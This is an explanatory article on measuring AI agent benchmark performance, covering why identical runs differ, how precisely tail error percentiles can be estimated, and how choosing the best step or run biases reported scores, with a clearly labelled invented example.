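# Reporting uncertainty in AI agent benchmarks: best-step selection, bootstrap intervals over replicates and outlier filtering

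## Runs, steps, replicates and what a score is meant to estimate

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it act repeatedly. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, carries out each action the model writes (running a command, opening a file), and returns the result so the model can write the next action. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of time. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. They often report the outcome as a single number, such as the share of tasks solved or the size of a prediction error. That number depends partly on chance, because an agent rarely produces the same result twice on the same task. It also depends on which of the agent's intermediate results the evaluator chose to score.

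A run, or trajectory, is one attempt by an agent at a task, from its first action to its last. A step is a point in a run at which the agent has a result that could be scored, such as a newly fitted predictive model; there may be dozens of actions between steps. Replicates are independent runs of the same agent on the same task with the same settings. Terms vary, and Anthropic, for instance, calls each attempt a trial and its full record a transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent's score reflects the harness and the model together, so "the same agent" means the same harness and the same model.

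### Why identical settings give different results

Much of the variation starts with the way a language model produces text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

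The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability is spread across the tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent choosing among four actions, each treated as a single token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top-scoring action, looking up the order, has a probability of 0.637, so the agent does something else more than a third of the time. At 0.5, the probability rises to 0.869.

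A different token can make an agent run a different command, whereas in a chatbot it often changes only the wording. The command's output is added to the text the model reads, so it can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

Other differences come from outside the model. Web pages and databases change between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists tool errors, slow responses, limits on how often an agent may call a service, and the rules for retries and timeouts. Timing matters most when a task has a time limit, since an agent on a busy server may run fewer experiments than the same agent on a quiet one. Fixing the random seed makes the draws repeatable but does not affect these external differences.

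Scoring can also add noise, particularly when a second language model acts as judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports repeated runs and repeated judging for agents built on two models. Repeating the whole evaluation three times gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points in the success rate. Judging one fixed set of runs three times gave 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the judge's contribution was clearly not negligible.

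A model can give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports sending one request to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and receiving 80 different answers. It traces the differences to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. The last digits of the token scores therefore shift from one request to the next. When two tokens nearly tie, such a shift can change which one ranks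 first, and the outputs then differ from that point on.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) identifies another cause, the reuse of stored computations from earlier requests. This can change an answer even when the server handles requests one at a time. Engineers can write arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on the batch, but these are slower. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415 when a single request in the batch required repeatable output. An evaluator who uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot control any of this.

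### How much runs differ

The largest measurement of this variation comes from coding. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues in which automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, the one recommended for the model and zero, and sent each of the twelve combinations through all 500 tasks ten times. That makes 60,000 trajectories. (They use "run" for one pass over the whole benchmark and "step" for one exchange between the model and its tools.)

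Each pass yields one score, the percentage of tasks solved. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten passes lay between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. At temperature zero it was between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and no pairing of model and scaffold varied less at zero than at its recommended temperature. A gain of two or three points between single passes of two agents, which is the size of many published improvements, could therefore be luck. For comparing two agents, Bjarnason and colleagues give the approximate number of passes that each one needs as

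n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ the difference to detect, with an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes 9 passes of each agent and a one-point difference takes 36.

An agent's results vary much more between attempts at a single task than they do when averaged over 500 tasks. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% all five times. It would therefore both succeed and fail on about 37% of tasks.

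Two runs with different outcomes can differ only slightly at first. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens in two attempts at an issue in the web framework Django. At token 94, one attempt continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first attempt then searched a single file, inserted its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

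The same thing happens on scientific tasks, where scores can take any value instead of pass or fail. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tasks from astrophysics and genomics: estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, answering astronomy questions, recognising promoter regions in DNA, and predicting how RNA folds. Each task had a published specialist model, which the agent had to find and operate. The researchers varied five settings: how much they told the agent (four levels), how it reasoned (three), how firmly they prompted it to check its work (four), its time limit (three) and the size of its language model (three). They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on every task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

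Their score is the share of a gap that the agent closes,

G = (S − B) / (R − B),

where S is the agent's score, B the score of the bare language model and R that of the specialist model. An agent that matches the specialist gets 1. The measure makes no sense for the astronomy questions, on which the bare model beats the specialist, so the main analysis pools the other three tasks. It divides the variance of G into a part between configurations and a part between runs of the same configuration. Among genuine attempts, meaning completed runs that beat a trivial answer by a set margin, about 54% of the variance was between runs of the same configuration.

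The 54% figure is based only on genuine attempts. This restriction selects runs by their outcome, which can bias the estimate, so Wiedmann and colleagues also report the share for all completed runs, which is about 61%. Neither figure covers runs that ended without an answer, which made up 38% of the runs on RNA folding. The share due to noise also depends on how much the configurations differ. This grid ranged from no guidance to a full recipe; with a narrower range of settings and the same noise, the share would be larger.

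The noise also depends on the setting. On the redshift task, completed runs given the full recipe reproduced the specialist's score of 0.753 under every time limit. With less information, between 66% and 92% of completed runs failed to make a genuine attempt.

A third experiment covers the kind of work that matters most here, an agent improving a predictive model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents edit the training code of a model that predicts late flights. The agents could test their versions on one set of flights, and their final version was scored on a million others that they never saw. The score was the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Six pairings of agent and language model made 52 runs each. Excluding runs that broke the task's data rules, the typical standard deviation between runs of one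 pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Retraining the same final code changed the score by only about 0.0002 in the runs they checked, so nearly all of the spread came from differences in the code the agents wrote.

Runs sometimes vary less than this. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each and got the same score every time on 48 of them. It fully solved 42 tasks every time and never fully solved six. By contrast, in *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, repeat attempts by two agents succeeded in only 49 of the 70 cases where the first attempt had succeeded, and in 16 of the 250 where it had failed. How much runs vary depends on the combination of agent and task, so the variation measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the variation on another.

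### Three quantities a score can estimate

Replicates show how much a score varies, but the evaluator must still define the target quantity, which is what the score is meant to estimate. Suppose an agent revises a predictive model over many steps, and let E(t) be the error that the model from step t would make on new cases. Nobody can observe E(t) directly, because any test uses a limited number of cases. An evaluator can define at least three different targets from E(t).

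One target is the error of the submitted result. If the agent submits the model from step h, the target is the average of E(h) over runs. This suits a user who will use the agent's output unchanged. It counts the agent's choice of when to stop and which version to keep as part of its performance, so an agent that finds a good model halfway through and then makes it worse is scored on the worse model. The flight-delay experiment used this target.

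A score can also estimate the error of the best result reached, which is the average over runs of the smallest E(t) in each run. This measures what the agent could produce at some point in a run, whether or not it recognised the result as its best. The same idea applies across whole runs. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) explicitly treats its benchmark as a probe for discoveries, where the question is whether the best of several runs yields a new insight, and does not use it to rank agents. That is a reasonable aim if somebody can recognise the best result and use it. It becomes a problem when the evaluator finds the best step using answers that the agent or its user would not have, which is called oracle selection. The score used to select a step also tends to overstate how good that step is, for reasons covered in a separate section.

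The remaining target is the chance that a run succeeds, where success might mean that the tests pass or that E(h) falls below a stated limit. For a single attempt, this chance is called pass@1. If each attempt at a task succeeds with chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 42% chance of three successes. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same behaviour every time. A success rate counts a run that narrowly misses the limit the same as one whose predictions are useless.

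These targets can rank agents differently. An agent that sometimes produces an excellent model and sometimes a terrible one may beat a consistently mediocre agent on the best result reached but do worse on the average error of its submissions.

The evaluator also has to decide which tasks the score is meant to cover. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider population of tasks it represents. In their example, three quarters of the tasks in the population are of a kind the agent solves 20% of the time, and the rest are of a kind it solves 80% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%, and a different mix of tasks would change that figure even if the agent stayed the same. More replicates can make the estimate for a fixed benchmark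 arbitrarily precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about tasks the benchmark left out.

### An example with invented numbers

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example, with invented numbers. An agent builds a model that predicts some measured quantity, and it revises the model over 20 steps. The evaluator scores the model from every step on the same 100 test cases. For each case it takes the absolute error, the distance between prediction and truth, and it reports the 95th percentile of the 100 errors, roughly the value that only the worst 5% exceed. This score is an error metric, so smaller is better, and it describes the tail, the large-error end of the distribution. The agent makes five replicates.

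In each replicate, the evaluator picks the best step, which is the one with the smallest 95th percentile on a selection set of 100 test cases. It then scores that step again on a fresh set of test cases that played no part in the choice. It also scores the final step, whose model the agent submits, on the fresh set.

| Replicate | Best step, selection set | Same step, fresh set | Final step (handed in), fresh set |
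|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 8.8 |

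## The tail of an error metric and how precisely it can be measured

Each score in the agent example is the 95th percentile of 100 absolute errors, and only a few of the test cases determine it.

### Measures of the tail

The simplest summary of a set of absolute errors is their mean. The 95th percentile, often written Q95, is the smallest value that at least 95% of the errors do not exceed. If the test cases resemble future ones, a new prediction has about a 5% chance of an error larger than Q95.

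Some fields instead report the share of cases whose error exceeds a fixed tolerance, whereas a percentile gives the error size at a fixed share of cases. This share suits applications with a known error limit but, like a success rate, doesn't reflect how far errors exceed it. The average of the worst 5% of errors does reflect how large the worst errors are. The maximum error depends on a single case and tends to rise with the size of the test set, since more cases give more chances of a large error.

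An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 shows how much these measures can differ. The share of errors larger than x is e^(−x), so Q95 is ln 20, or 3.00. The worst 5% of errors average 4.00. The largest of 100 errors averages 5.19, and the largest of 1,000 averages 7.49. Pernot, Huang and Savin (2020), in *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*, favour Q95 for chemistry benchmarks partly because outliers affect it much less than they affect the maximum.

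### Why scientific users look at the tail

A method with a lower mean error can still make larger errors in the tail. Pernot and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the energy that holds a molecule together: MP2, a standard approximation in quantum chemistry, and a machine-learning model. On 6,211 molecules, the machine-learning model had a slightly lower mean error than MP2 (1.26 kcal/mol against 1.31) and came within 1 kcal/mol of the reference value for 65% of molecules, against 46% for MP2. But its Q95, the 95th percentile of the errors, was 4.7 kcal/mol, against 3.35 for MP2. MP2 is therefore the better choice for users who cannot tolerate occasional large errors, while others might choose the machine-learning model.

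The mean absolute error alone would not have shown this. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, Q95 is about 2.46 times the mean absolute error. Multiplying by that ratio gives 3.2 for MP2, close to the measured value, but 3.1 for the machine-learning model, far too low. Pernot and Savin (2018), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, tried a similar conversion on a range of chemistry methods, and it clearly underestimated Q95 for all but one.

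Astronomers have the same concern when they estimate a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from its brightness in a few colour filters instead of a full spectrum. Hartley, Paltani and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1)*, checked such estimates from the Euclid space telescope against spectra. They divide each error by one plus the true redshift and call a galaxy an outlier if the result is above 0.15 or below −0.15. The mission requires fewer than 10% outliers, but they found about 20% at the survey's nominal depth. The median error was −0.001. Excluding the outliers changed the mean from −0.064 to 0.002.

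Hartley and colleagues publish figures both with and without outliers. They include the figures without outliers because these describe the well-measured galaxies and because some outliers come from faulty reference spectra, but they warn that such figures tend to look unrealistically good. They also point out that ordinary scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 would by itself put 13% of galaxies beyond the outlier limit, so many of the outliers may not be gross failures. According to *Euclid preparation. Impact of redshift distribution uncertainties on the joint analysis* (2026), even a small share of catastrophically wrong redshifts can significantly affect cosmological results. Outliers can be common even when typical errors are small. The eight methods in *Photometric Redshift Estimation for Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2025) had a scatter of about 0.03 and outlier fractions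 around 10%.

In molecular simulation, chemists use machine-learning models to predict the force on each atom, move the atoms accordingly and repeat. One badly wrong force can crash the simulation, so *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) treats the maximum force error separately from the average. Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *FP-DeErr*, tested eleven force models on a large set of materials. One of them, UMA, predicted the size of the force to within 0.01 eV/Å for 15% of atoms, a share that only three other models beat. Yet it also had the largest share of errors above 5 eV/Å, at 0.65%. Its mean error was 0.56 eV/Å, the worst of the eleven, but nearly four-fifths of that came from the 2.7% of atoms with errors above 1 eV/Å. Without those atoms, the mean fell to 0.12 eV/Å.

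UMA's large errors also depended on the test set. On structures from a dataset used to train it, UMA was among the most accurate models for atoms far from equilibrium. The tail of a model's errors may therefore differ from one set of cases to another.

### The standard error of a percentile

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a different Q95. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a large number n of independent cases, the standard error of the percentile Q at level q (0.95 for the 95th) is approximately

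SE(Q) = √(q(1 − q)/n) / f(Q),

where f(Q) is the density of errors at the percentile, meaning the share of cases per unit of error in that neighbourhood.

The numerator is the standard error of the share of cases with errors below the true Q95. With 100 cases it is √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.022, so typically 95 cases, give or take about two, fall below the true Q95. The value reported as the 95th percentile may therefore be the 93rd or the 97th. Dividing by the density converts this uncertainty into units of error. A shift of two percentage points changes the value much more in a sparse tail than where errors are densely packed.

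For exponential errors with a mean of 1, the density at Q95 is 0.05. The standard error is therefore 0.022/0.05 = 0.44, or 15% of the true value of 3.00. The true 93rd and 97th percentiles, 2.66 and 3.51, span about the same range. The mean of the same 100 errors has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.10, or 10%. The percentile is less precise because only about five cases lie beyond it. The other tail measures are no better:

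| Measure (exponential errors, 100 cases) | Expected value | Standard error | Relative to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 3.00 | 0.44 | 15% |
| Average of worst 5% | 4.00 | 0.62 | 16% |
| Maximum | 5.19 | 1.28 | 25% |
| Share of cases beyond 3.0 | 5.0% | 2.2 points | 44% |

If the errors in the agent example were roughly exponential, each score near 3 would have a standard error of about 0.4. The best steps' scores on the fresh set range from 2.7 to 3.2, so they would give little reason to prefer one replicate's model to another's. If every replicate used the same fresh cases, part of this noise would cancel in a comparison, because the same hard cases would raise all the scores. When an evaluator picks the smallest of 20 such scores, the noise also biases the selected score downward.

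Adding cases reduces the standard error slowly. If errors are exponentially distributed, reducing it to 5% of the value takes 400 cases for the mean and about 850 for Q95.

A heavier tail makes Q95 harder to measure precisely. Suppose the errors are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and are again scaled to have a mean of 1. Q95 is now 3.14, close to its previous value, but the density there drops from 0.05 to 0.033. The standard error of Q95 rises to 0.66, or 21%, while that of the mean rises only to 0.13, or 13%, so the gap between the two percentages widens from 5 points to 8.

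The mean also depends on the tail, so the gap does not keep growing in relative terms. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 2, the same formulas give relative standard errors of 73% for the mean and 42% for Q95. Q95 is then the steadier measure, because a few enormous errors dominate the mean.

### When the formula is unreliable

The formula assumes independent cases. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a network simulation that produces a million packet delays in one run. Those delays share one network and one random seed, so treating them as independent makes the uncertainty look far too small. Forces on atoms in the same molecule raise the same problem. Repetition does not make up for too few cases either, so five replicates scored on the same 100 cases still provide only 100 cases. Krishnamachari notes that the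 99th percentile from a run with too few observations is unstable however often the researcher repeats the run.

The formula also requires the density in the tail, which an evaluator has to estimate from the few cases there. Jahanshahi and Zhu (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of performance boundaries in robotic systems through extreme quantile estimation*, show how much the density matters. They measured how far a robot arm strayed from its intended path at eight speeds, and estimated the 2nd percentile of the error at each speed. This is the small-error end of the distribution, but the same formula applies with q = 0.02. At the lowest speed, 11,022 measurements and a density of 0.26 per millimetre give a standard error of about 0.005 mm. At the highest speed, with 1,089 measurements and a density of 0.0034 per millimetre, the standard error was 1.26 mm. The smaller number of measurements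 increased the standard error by a factor of about 3, and the lower density increased it by a factor of about 76.

Even the 1.26 mm is doubtful, because it implies a 95% interval about 4.9 mm wide, whereas a bootstrap that resampled whole arm movements gave a width of about 2.3 mm. Jahanshahi and Zhu attribute the discrepancy to the density estimate, which is small and unstable, and base their conclusions on the bootstrap. The formula is more useful for planning the size of a test set than for calculating the final interval.

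They also chose the 2nd percentile so that at least about 20 measurements would lie beyond it at every speed. At the 0.5th percentile, the sparsest speed had only five measurements beyond it, and the curve they fitted across speeds matched the points much less well. Leaving 20 cases beyond the 95th percentile requires a test set of 400. The agent example has 100 cases, so only five lie beyond its 95th percentile.

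### Percentile formulas

Two people can compute different 95th percentiles from the same errors if their software uses different rules. With 100 errors sorted from smallest to largest, the 95th percentile lies somewhere between the 95th and 96th errors, and the rule determines where. R Project's *Sample Quantiles*, a help page for the statistical language R, defines nine rules, numbered as types 1 to 9. For quantile q of n errors, type 7, the default in R and the Python library NumPy, uses position (n − 1)q + 1. Here that is 95.05, which is 5% of the way from the 95th error to the 96th. Type 6, which Minitab, SPSS and Python's built-in statistics module use, takes position (n + 1)q, or 95.95, which is 95% of the way.

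The statisticians Rob Hyndman and Yanan Fan catalogued the nine rules in a 1996 paper and recommended type 8, hoping that software packages would adopt one definition. Twenty years later, Hyndman called the paper a complete failure in that respect because no major package had made type 8 its default (quoted in Peters, 2018, *Adding quantile to the statistics module*).

The choice matters most for small test sets, where neighbouring errors in the tail lie far apart. For exponential errors with a true Q95 of 3.00, the three rules give these results on average:

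| Rule | Average Q95, 100 cases | Average Q95, 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Type 7 | 2.91 | 2.65 |
| Type 8 | 3.03 | 3.25 |
| Type 6 | 3.09 | 3.55 |

With 100 cases, the difference between types 6 and 7 is about 6%, less than half the standard error. But the difference is systematic, so averaging over many test sets does not remove it. With 20 cases, type 6 gives a result about a third higher than type 7. An agent scored with type 7 could therefore appear to beat an identical agent scored with type 6.

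The choice of percentile estimator can reverse a finding. In the robot study, the usual sample percentile fell by 0.58 mm between the two highest speeds. When Jahanshahi and Zhu switched to the Harrell–Davis estimator, which takes a weighted average of all the sorted values, the percentile rose by 0.29 mm. A report should therefore name the estimator and the number of cases, for example "95th percentile of 100 absolute errors, type 7".

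### Equal percentiles, different worst errors

Q95 does not depend on the size of the errors above it. Suppose two steps of the agent's run produce models with the same errors on 95 of the 100 test cases, and these errors average 0.90 and the largest is 2.9. The five remaining errors are 3.1, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.9 for step A, and 3.1, 3.5, 6, 14 and 40 for step B.

| Measure | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
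| Mean error | 1.03 | 1.52 |
| 95th percentile (type 7) | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Average of worst 5% | 3.44 | 13.32 |
| Maximum | 3.9 | 40 |
| Share of cases beyond 5 | 0% | 3% |

All nine rules give the two steps equal percentiles because each rule uses only the 95th and 96th errors. If step B's 95th error were 2.8 instead of 2.9, an evaluator choosing the smallest Q95 would pick step B, despite its error of 40.

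Real models show the same pattern. Leonardi, Bonev and Riesen (2026), in *MARA*, report force errors for the widely used model MACE on ten molecules. Azobenzene and salicylic acid had similar 95th percentiles (0.233 and 0.231 kcal/mol/Å) and the same 99th percentile (0.266), but their maximum errors were 0.65 and 1.16. UMA is a more serious case. Only 2.7% of its errors exceeded 1 eV/Å, so its Q95 must lie below 1. For the older model M3GNet, 10.8% did, so its Q95 must lie above 1. Ranking by Q95 would put UMA ahead of M3GNet, although UMA had the largest share of errors above 5 eV/Å.

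Reporting the maximum and the average of the worst 5% alongside Q95 would show the difference between steps A and B. But these measures can only reflect failures that occur in the test set. A model that fails badly on 1% of cases has a 37% chance of showing no such failure in a test set of 100 cases.

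## Why the best step looks better than it is

In the agent example, the evaluator reports the lowest of 20 noisy scores. The evaluator is more likely to pick a step whose score is too low by chance, so the reported score tends to be lower than the chosen step's error on new cases.

### The argument and its proof

The argument has three premises:

1. Each step's score is a noisy estimate of that step's true error.
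2. The evaluator reports the smallest score.
3. The same test cases determine the choice of step and supply its reported score.

If all three hold, the reported score is on average below the true error of the chosen step. The difference is the same-data bias.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, give an extreme case. Suppose 1,000 programs each try to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. Any one program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but there is an 18% chance that at least one of the thousand will. Someone who saw only the top score might conclude that the program behind it can predict coin flips. On 20 new flips, that program would get 10 right on average.

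The proof is short. Let S(t) be the score of step t, and suppose that its average over many possible test sets is the true error E(t). Whatever the test set, the smallest score cannot exceed the score of any particular step j:

min S(t) ≤ S(j).

Averaging both sides over test sets gives

average of min S(t) ≤ E(j).

This holds for every step j, including the one with the smallest true error, so the expected minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the expectations. The chosen step, c, cannot have a smaller true error than the best step either. Therefore

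average of min S(t) ≤ min E(t) ≤ average of E(c).

The left-hand side is the expected reported score, and the right-hand side is the expected true error of the selected step. The proof requires the scores to be unbiased, but not independent or normally distributed. The type 7 Q95 is slightly biased. For 100 exponential errors, it averages 2.91, while the true value is 3.00. To allow for this, E(t) can instead mean the average score on fresh test sets of the same size.

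Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the first inequality for the maximum of several averages, which is the same result with the signs reversed. He also shows that the bias is zero only if the truly best option always gets the best score. Earlier authors had found the bias in other fields. Van Hasselt lists work on auctions from 1971 and on economics and decision analysis from the 2000s, and Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, cite a 1984 paper by Harrison and March. Smith and Winkler (2006) introduced the name "optimizer's curse" in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that a decision-maker should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

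Cawley and Talbot (2010) give the machine-learning warning most relevant to best-step selection in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They chose a classifier's settings by minimising its error on a small validation set, and noted that the minimised error was "strongly biased" and should not be used to estimate performance.

Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the problem lies in the estimate of the chosen option's value, not in the choice itself. If all 20 steps are equally good, choosing the one with the lowest score does no harm, but that score still underestimates the step's true score.

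### The size of the bias for equally good steps

Suppose that all 20 steps have a true Q95 of 3.00 and that each score has a standard error of 0.44, the value for 100 exponential errors. If the noise is normal and independent between steps, the expected report for k steps is

3.00 − 0.44 × m(k),

where m(k) is the average distance, in standard errors, between the smallest of k normal draws and their mean. For 20 draws m is 1.87, so the expected report is 2.18, which is 27% below the true value. A calculation from the exponential distribution itself, without the normal approximation, also gives about 2.2.

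In the agent example, the noise isn't independent across steps, because the evaluator scores all 20 steps on the same 100 test cases. If that set contains few hard cases, all 20 scores will be lower. This shared noise makes the reported score less certain but doesn't affect which step scores lowest, so the bias comes only from the noise that differs between steps. If the noise in any two scores has correlation ρ, the part specific to each step has a standard deviation of 0.44 × √(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.75, this is 0.22, and the expected reported score for 20 steps is 2.59.

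| Equally good steps | Expected report, independent noise | Expected report, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.66 |
| 20 | 2.18 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.45 |

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition from one trial shot each. With enough poor archers in the trial, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. He adds that similar candidates tend to be lucky together, so they produce less bias than the same number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.75 between steps, 20 steps produce about as much bias as three or four independent ones. Steps are usually more correlated when an agent makes small changes to one model than when it keeps starting again with a new method.

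The bias also affects comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents produce equally good models at every step, but one takes 10 steps and the other 50. With independent noise, their expected reported scores are 2.32 and 2.01 respectively, so the agent with the longer run appears about 0.3 better. With a correlation of 0.75, the difference is about 0.15. More replicates would not remove this difference but would make it look more certain. A time limit can cause the same problem, because a faster agent produces more scores to choose from.

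The bias doesn't always cancel, even when two agents take the same number of steps. Suppose one agent's models have exponential errors, with a true Q95 of 3.00, and another's have the heavier-tailed lognormal errors described earlier, with a true Q95 of 3.14. The second agent's scores are noisier. With 20 independent steps each, the expected reported scores are about 2.2 for the first agent and 2.1 for the second, so the worse agent appears better.

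Cawley and Talbot found a similar effect with a different biased protocol, in which researchers tune a method on a few splits of the data and reuse the settings on all of them. The protocol overstated performance most for methods with the noisiest tuning criteria, which hid how poorly those methods performed.

The bias can be larger if the noise isn't normal. Van Hasselt quotes an upper limit for any distribution, which for k equally noisy scores is the standard error times √(k − 1). For 20 steps the limit is 1.92, compared with a bias of 0.82 for normal noise. Q95 scores are unlikely to come near the limit, because they are skewed towards high values and the bias comes from the low ones.

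### Other metrics reported for the chosen step

When an evaluator chooses a step by its Q95 and also reports its mean error on the same cases, the mean is biased downward too, even though it wasn't used directly to choose the step. A test set that happens to contain few large errors for a step lowers both that step's Q95 and its mean.

If the noise in the two metrics is jointly normal, with correlation r, and independent between steps, the expected understatement of the mean error is

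r × SE(mean) × m(k).

The bias in the mean error is therefore proportional to its correlation with Q95. For 100 exponential errors, this correlation is about 0.69 and the standard error of the mean is 0.10. Choosing among 20 equally good steps by Q95 lowers the expected mean error from 1.00 to about 0.87, a 13% understatement that is about half the relative bias in Q95 itself. If the correlation between steps is 0.75, the step-specific noise in both metrics is halved and the expected mean error is about 0.94.

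Choosing the best step by Q95 would not bias a metric whose noise is uncorrelated with the noise in Q95. Few measures of prediction error on the same test cases are likely to meet that condition.

### Same-data bias and oracle selection

Oracle selection can also make a best-step report misleading, even when the scores have no noise, because the agent may have submitted a different step.

In the invented results for the five replicates, the best steps average 2.20 on the selection set and 3.00 on the fresh set. The final steps, which the agent submitted, average 4.20 on the fresh set. The best steps' selection-set average is therefore 2.00 lower than the submitted models' fresh-set average. Same-data bias accounts for 0.80 of this difference and oracle selection for 1.20. Almost all of the 1.20 comes from replicate 5, in which the agent had a model that scored 3.1 on the fresh set but submitted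 one that scored 8.8.

As the test set grows, the noise shrinks and the same-data bias goes to zero. The oracle part remains, and may even grow, because with unlimited cases the evaluator would always find the truly best step. Scoring the chosen step on a fresh test set also removes only the same-data bias.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for research agents, asked agents to improve machine-learning code over many iterations. It originally defined its main metric, performance, as the best test-set result across all iterations. The test set was held out from training, but taking the best of its scores made it the selection set. The metric is therefore open to same-data bias, and also to oracle selection whenever the agent could not have identified the best iteration itself.

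Researchers had a similar debate about agents that learn to play Atari video games. The 2015 DQN paper evaluated its agent regularly during training, then tested the best version in a new set of games. Many later papers copied this protocol. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) objected mainly that it hides instability. In Centipede, an older learning method reached a high score early and then collapsed, while DQN had a much lower best score but was more stable. A table of best scores would show the older method's high score but not its collapse.

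Machado and colleagues also noted that the best score seen during training is a biased estimate of the agent's best performance, and that a second, independent evaluation of the version that achieved it avoids the bias. Such an evaluation would not answer their main objection, because it would not measure the collapse that followed. They proposed reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, and averaged the last 100 episodes before each of four points in training. This measures the agent's performance at a fixed point rather than that of the best policy it found. For an agent that builds models, the nearest equivalent is the score of the submitted step.

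### Choosing a step and choosing a run

The evaluator in the example chooses one step in each run and then averages over the runs. Choosing the best run and reporting only that one would have different consequences.

Averaging over runs does not remove the bias from choosing the best step, because every run's result is biased in the same direction. If the 20 steps are equally good and their noise is independent, the expected average is about 2.2 whether there are five replicates or a thousand.

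Choosing the best run adds a further selection, but runs often differ in quality, so the chosen run may really be better than average. Suppose the true Q95 of the submitted models varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.30 around a mean of 3.00, and the evaluator scores each model once, on its own 100 cases, with a standard error of 0.44. If the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of five scores averages 2.38, while the true Q95 of the chosen run averages 2.80. The chosen run therefore looks 0.62 better than average, of which 0.20 is real and 0.42 is luck. These two parts are proportional to the variances, which are 0.09 for real differences between runs and 0.19 for noise.

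An evaluator who makes both choices takes the lowest of 100 scores. If all the steps in all five runs were equally good and the noise were independent, the expected lowest score would be 1.90.

*TraceML* (2026), a study of agents working on machine-learning competitions for up to twelve hours, lists the best score each run reached separately. On one competition, where a lower error is better, the baseline scored 0.510, and two runs with the study's harness scored 0.505 and 0.517. Reporting only the better run would have suggested an improvement, but the two results together give no clear evidence of one.

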